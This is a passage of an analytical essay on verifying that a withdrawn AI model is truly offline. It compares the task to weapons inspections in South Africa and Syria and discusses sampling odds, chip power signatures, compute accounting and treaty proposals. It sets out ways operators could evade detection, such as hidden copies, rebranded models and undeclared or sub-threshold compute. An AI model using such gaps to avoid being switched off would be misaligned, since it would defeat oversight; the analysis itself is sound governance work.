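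It is easier to give a credible guarantee to a company than to an armed group. Walter notes that fighters may reject a disarmament plan that is 95% safe, because the other 5% could mean their deaths. A company can treat a 5% risk that officials will break their word as a business cost. It can also sue, whereas the sides in a civil war have no court that both accept. Anthropic's injunction against the Pentagon's measures shows that a lawsuit can protect a company, though a judge has much less to review in an export-control order. The commitment problem is therefore probably worst for foreign hosts and anonymous holders, who can't easily use the courts of the country that issued the order.

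The comparison with disarmament is weakest when it comes to copying. A person who hands in a rifle no longer has it, but an operator can surrender a model's weights and keep a copy. A government that paid for the weights might therefore get nothing. It would do better to pay the operator to keep the model out of use, in instalments that stop if the model reappears. The Liberian results suggest that the prospect of future payments can influence behaviour, though only if the operator thinks somebody would notice a breach.

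Copying could also make surrender less final, because a trusted third party could hold a sealed copy and return it if the government broke the agreement. Walter found that armed groups felt safer when each side could keep weapons the other could see, and a sealed copy might reassure an operator in a similar way. But someone could steal the copy, so this would not suit a model so dangerous that the government never intends to allow it back.

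## Checking that the systems are really off

A government that fines an operator for running a model, or pays it to stop, has to find out whether the model is off. That means checking at least five things: that the public can no longer reach the model, that the operator's staff have stopped using it, that resellers have stopped offering it, that the operator can account for every copy, and that the chips that used to run it are doing something else. Public access is by far the easiest to check.

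### From the public service to the chips

Officials can test public access by sending the model a request. Willison's script did this in June and showed to within two minutes when Fable 5 became unavailable. A failed request proves only that one account, in one place, can't reach the model under its old name. The operator might still serve selected customers or offer the model as a new product. Officials can test from ordinary accounts in several regions and compare a new product's answers with saved answers from the withdrawn model. A close match would justify questions but wouldn't prove that the two models are the same, because a developer's models often give similar answers.

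Nobody outside the company can test internal use this way. The operator's logs record which employees used the model and when, but the operator controls the logs. Staff may be a better source. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, though their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows of a secret service has a 5% chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is then 64% if twenty people know and 14% if three do. Interviews can also expose inconsistencies, unless the staff are good at lying.

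Resellers can confirm in writing that they have stopped offering the model, and officials can repeat the test requests on each platform. Officials can also check invoices, since a reseller that still bills customers for the model has evidently not withdrawn it. But the developer can list only the companies it has contracts with, and a business that runs a licensed copy for its own staff sends no invoices.

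Chips are harder to check because an honest operator will use them for another model, so a power meter would show busy chips whether or not the withdrawn model was still running. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip draws during training, inference and work unrelated to AI. Some of the recordings contain training hidden within a declared service. This method could help enforce a ban on training, but after a withdrawal inspectors need to know which of two models is answering requests, and the difference in current is probably much fainter.

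*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. In principle, inspectors could rerun some of the recorded requests on the permitted model and check whether the answers match. They would have to allow for small differences, because the same model can give slightly different answers on different runs. The method doesn't cover chips that the operator never declared.

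### Why an empty disk proves little

If inspectors search a disk and don't find a model's weights, they know only that the weights aren't on that disk. The operator may have kept an identical copy in another building or another country. It is much harder for an operator to prove that it doesn't have a model than to prove that it does, because it would have to rule out every place where a copy could be.

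Even the destruction of physical objects can be hard to verify. In August 2025, former Syrian weapons experts told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty banning such weapons, that 75 undeclared cylinders were near Aleppo. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that the cylinders were gone when inspectors arrived in January 2026. Syrian officials first said they didn't know where the cylinders were, then said that someone had removed them in December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, the inspectors saw pieces that might have come from gas cylinders.

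Watching an operator delete its model weights would not rule out another copy. Records of who copied the weights, and how much data left the building, make a hidden copy less likely, but only for the period they cover. They are most useful if the operator started keeping them long before it had any reason to cheat.

### Inspecting a sample of sites

Visiting every data centre is expensive, so inspectors may choose some at random. Suppose operators declare N sites and h of them still run the withdrawn model. If inspectors visit m sites, the chance that they find at least one offender is

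1 − C(N − h, m) / C(N, m)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only honest sites. The table gives the results for 50 declared sites.

| Sites breaking the rule | 5 inspections | 10 inspections | 25 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 36% | 76% |
| 5 | 42% | 69% | 97% |

Sampling works much better against widespread cheating than against a single offender. An operator that faces only a 20% chance of discovery, and has nothing else to lose, will comply only if the penalty is more than five times what it gains. If inspectors draw a new random sample of ten sites every month, their chance of visiting a lone offender rises from 20% in the first month to 93% over a year.

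These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a violation when they visit, and that operators don't know in advance which sites they will choose. If inspectors notice a violation only half the time, the 20% falls to 10%. The formula also covers only declared sites, so if the model is running at an undeclared one, inspectors could visit all fifty sites on the list and find nothing.

### South Africa's missing bombs

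Arms inspectors have long experience with incomplete lists. South Africa completed six nuclear bombs between 1979 and 1989 and made the uranium core for a seventh. Its president ordered them destroyed in February 1990. By September 1991, when the country accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), workers had melted down all the bomb-grade uranium. South Africa declared the uranium but didn't mention the bombs.

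A year later the inspectors reported that they had found no evidence that the declared list of facilities or the uranium inventory was incomplete. In March 1993 the president announced that the bombs had existed. The inspectors then had to work out how many there had been and whether any uranium was missing, although they had never seen a complete weapon.

The inspectors worked from production records. Natural uranium contains a little uranium-235, the form used in bombs. An enrichment plant concentrates it in part of the uranium and leaves less in the rest, but the total stays the same. If much less uranium-235 left the plant than entered it, the difference might be in a hidden bomb. The inspectors' first calculation showed a gap. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), they examined many thousands of operating records and technical reports on the plant's unusual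 chemical losses, which reduced the gap to within normal uncertainty. They also calculated how much bomb-grade uranium the plant could have produced, and the result was consistent with the declared amount.

The inspectors used other records to trace the uranium to the state arms company and back, and the numbers on the surviving bomb parts matched the factory's logbooks. But South Africa had finished destroying most of the weapons documents the day before the president's announcement, and it had kept no records of dismantling the first bomb. The IAEA therefore concluded only that it had found "no indication" that any sensitive parts remained usable.

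An inspector who took part in the campaign wrote for SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, that accounting for the uranium was complicated but well within the agency's abilities. The government had made it easier by inviting inspectors to every site associated with the programme, and it also arranged visits to other places they asked to see.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, after a poison-gas attack near Damascus. An international operation destroyed the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it declared, and inspectors verified that all 27 declared production facilities had been destroyed. But the inspectors kept finding gaps and contradictions in Syria's declaration. In May 2026 the OPCW reported that only 7 of the 26 issues it had raised since 2014 were resolved, and that the others involved potentially large quantities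 of undeclared or unverified weapons.

For more than a decade, inspectors knew that the declaration was unreliable but couldn't find what was missing. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government gave them access to sites, documents and former weapons experts. The OPCW learned of more than 100 possible locations besides the 26 that Assad's government had declared, and in May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack, according to UN News' *Syria*.

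In June, Syria's new government added a production facility, two storage facilities and hidden munitions to the country's chemical weapons declaration, according to its foreign minister (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). In August, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared bombs, its head told member states in November (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026)). Land mines, damaged buildings and missing records still slow the search.

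Russia questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame for the finds. A new government has a motive to incriminate its predecessor, but the inspectors had doubted the declaration for years before that government took power.

The two countries differed mainly in that South Africa's government had decided to give up its weapons before the inspectors arrived, while Assad's was still hiding some. Inspectors were much better at confirming that a government had disarmed than at finding weapons it had concealed. Inspections would probably work as well on a large AI company that had decided to comply as they did in South Africa. To find an operator that is hiding, a government will depend more on former employees, suppliers and customers.

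### An account of computing time

Inspectors can draw up a balance for computing time, as they did for South Africa's uranium, though not for model weights, because a chip can do only a limited amount of work in a day. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing an operator's declared workloads with the total work its chips have done, which inspectors could estimate from power meters and other sensors. If the declared workloads add up to less than that total, the chips have also done work the operator didn't declare.

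Even a small error in this estimate could leave ample room for a withdrawn model to go on answering requests. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 chips and inspectors can account for their work to within 4%. The remaining 4% equals the work of 40 chips running all the time, enough for five of the eight-chip servers that could each host a model with 1.05 trillion parameters. The same error might be tolerable under a limit on training, which takes thousands of chips.

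Inspectors also have to know that the data centre exists. Purchase records and chip location checks can help them look for missing chips, but a small operator may use hardware that nobody tracks. A small downloaded model can run on consumer graphics chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways of verifying and enforcing AI agreements, leaves these chips out of its analysis.

### Proposals for international limits on AI

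Researchers have developed most of these methods for possible treaties between states. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines five families of agreement. It makes pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics so that its conclusions don't depend on everything going well.

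Baker and colleagues, in a separate working paper from the RAND Corporation, propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

According to the proposal, each layer could verify compliance on its own once fully developed, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. It also says operators will probably be able to get around the three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. The three layers that rely on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. The proposal also covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, which is far more computing than a withdrawn model needs to serve a modest number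 of customers.

The most ambitious plan comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe. Verification is central to the plan because the two countries don't trust each other. The team accepts that the political will for this does not yet exist.

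*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects violators to have small secret data centres at most. They would do forbidden research there but would want to use large, monitored data centres for training, where inspectors reviewing the logs and training data might catch them. Inspectors would largely lose that opportunity with a withdrawn model, because it is already trained and its operator can avoid the monitored data centres altogether.

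*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary inspection visits to data centres as deployable now, although they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level combines short-notice visits, hardware tests and continuous monitoring designed to detect deception. The researchers who drew up the scale say its highest levels are not yet feasible.

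*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends that governments start with export controls. Officials would gain experience checking where chips are and who uses them before anyone relied on the same methods for a treaty. This seems sensible, but success with exports would only partly show whether officials could verify a withdrawal, which depends on what the chips are running.

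### Trade secrets and security

Giving inspectors more access increases the risk to operators. Model weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train fit in a single file, and the machines that run them also handle customers' private data. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose such information, hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs the verification system. For devices that can also switch chips off, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

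Some checks reveal very little confidential information. A government can check whether a customer's declared use of chips fits its line of business, a check that the study of chip exports rates as not invasive. An audit of how much computing power a cloud company supplied to each customer is relatively invasive, though it need not involve reading anyone's data. Inspectors can identify a model without taking its file away by comparing a short code calculated from the file's contents with one the developer supplied. But the code changes if the operator alters even one number in the weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the model is a different one.

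*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring companies or states to expose their secrets. That may be right for large data centres, but the technical layers are not yet reliable enough to assume it. Until they are, inspectors will need some access to sensitive places. If an inspector leaks secrets, a company can sue its own government and the government can prosecute the inspector, but these remedies are of little use when the inspector works for a rival state.

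Some evidence is too dangerous to keep or publish. The IAEA team advised South Africa to destroy drawings and bomb parts that could reveal the design, and to keep the remaining archive for only three months in case of further questions. The Northern Ireland commission withheld its weapons inventory for the safety of the groups that had disarmed. An AI inspectorate could publish its methods and conclusions while keeping the locations of stored weights secret, but the public would then have to trust it.

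How intrusive the checks should be depends on the model and the operator. For the June suspension, test requests and written confirmation from the cloud companies were probably enough, because Anthropic had so much to lose by cheating. A model that could help people build weapons would justify unannounced visits and protected interviews with staff, especially if the operator had resisted the order.

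Even then, inspections can create the danger they are meant to prevent, because somebody could leak the weights as a result of a visit. Suppose all fifty declared sites still store the weights and each visit has a one in a thousand chance of causing a leak. Ten visits a month for a year would give inspectors the 93% chance of visiting a lone offender, but also an 11% chance of causing a leak. It would be safer for the operator to keep one sealed copy for investigators and delete the rest before inspections begin, so that most visits are to sites that no longer hold the weights.
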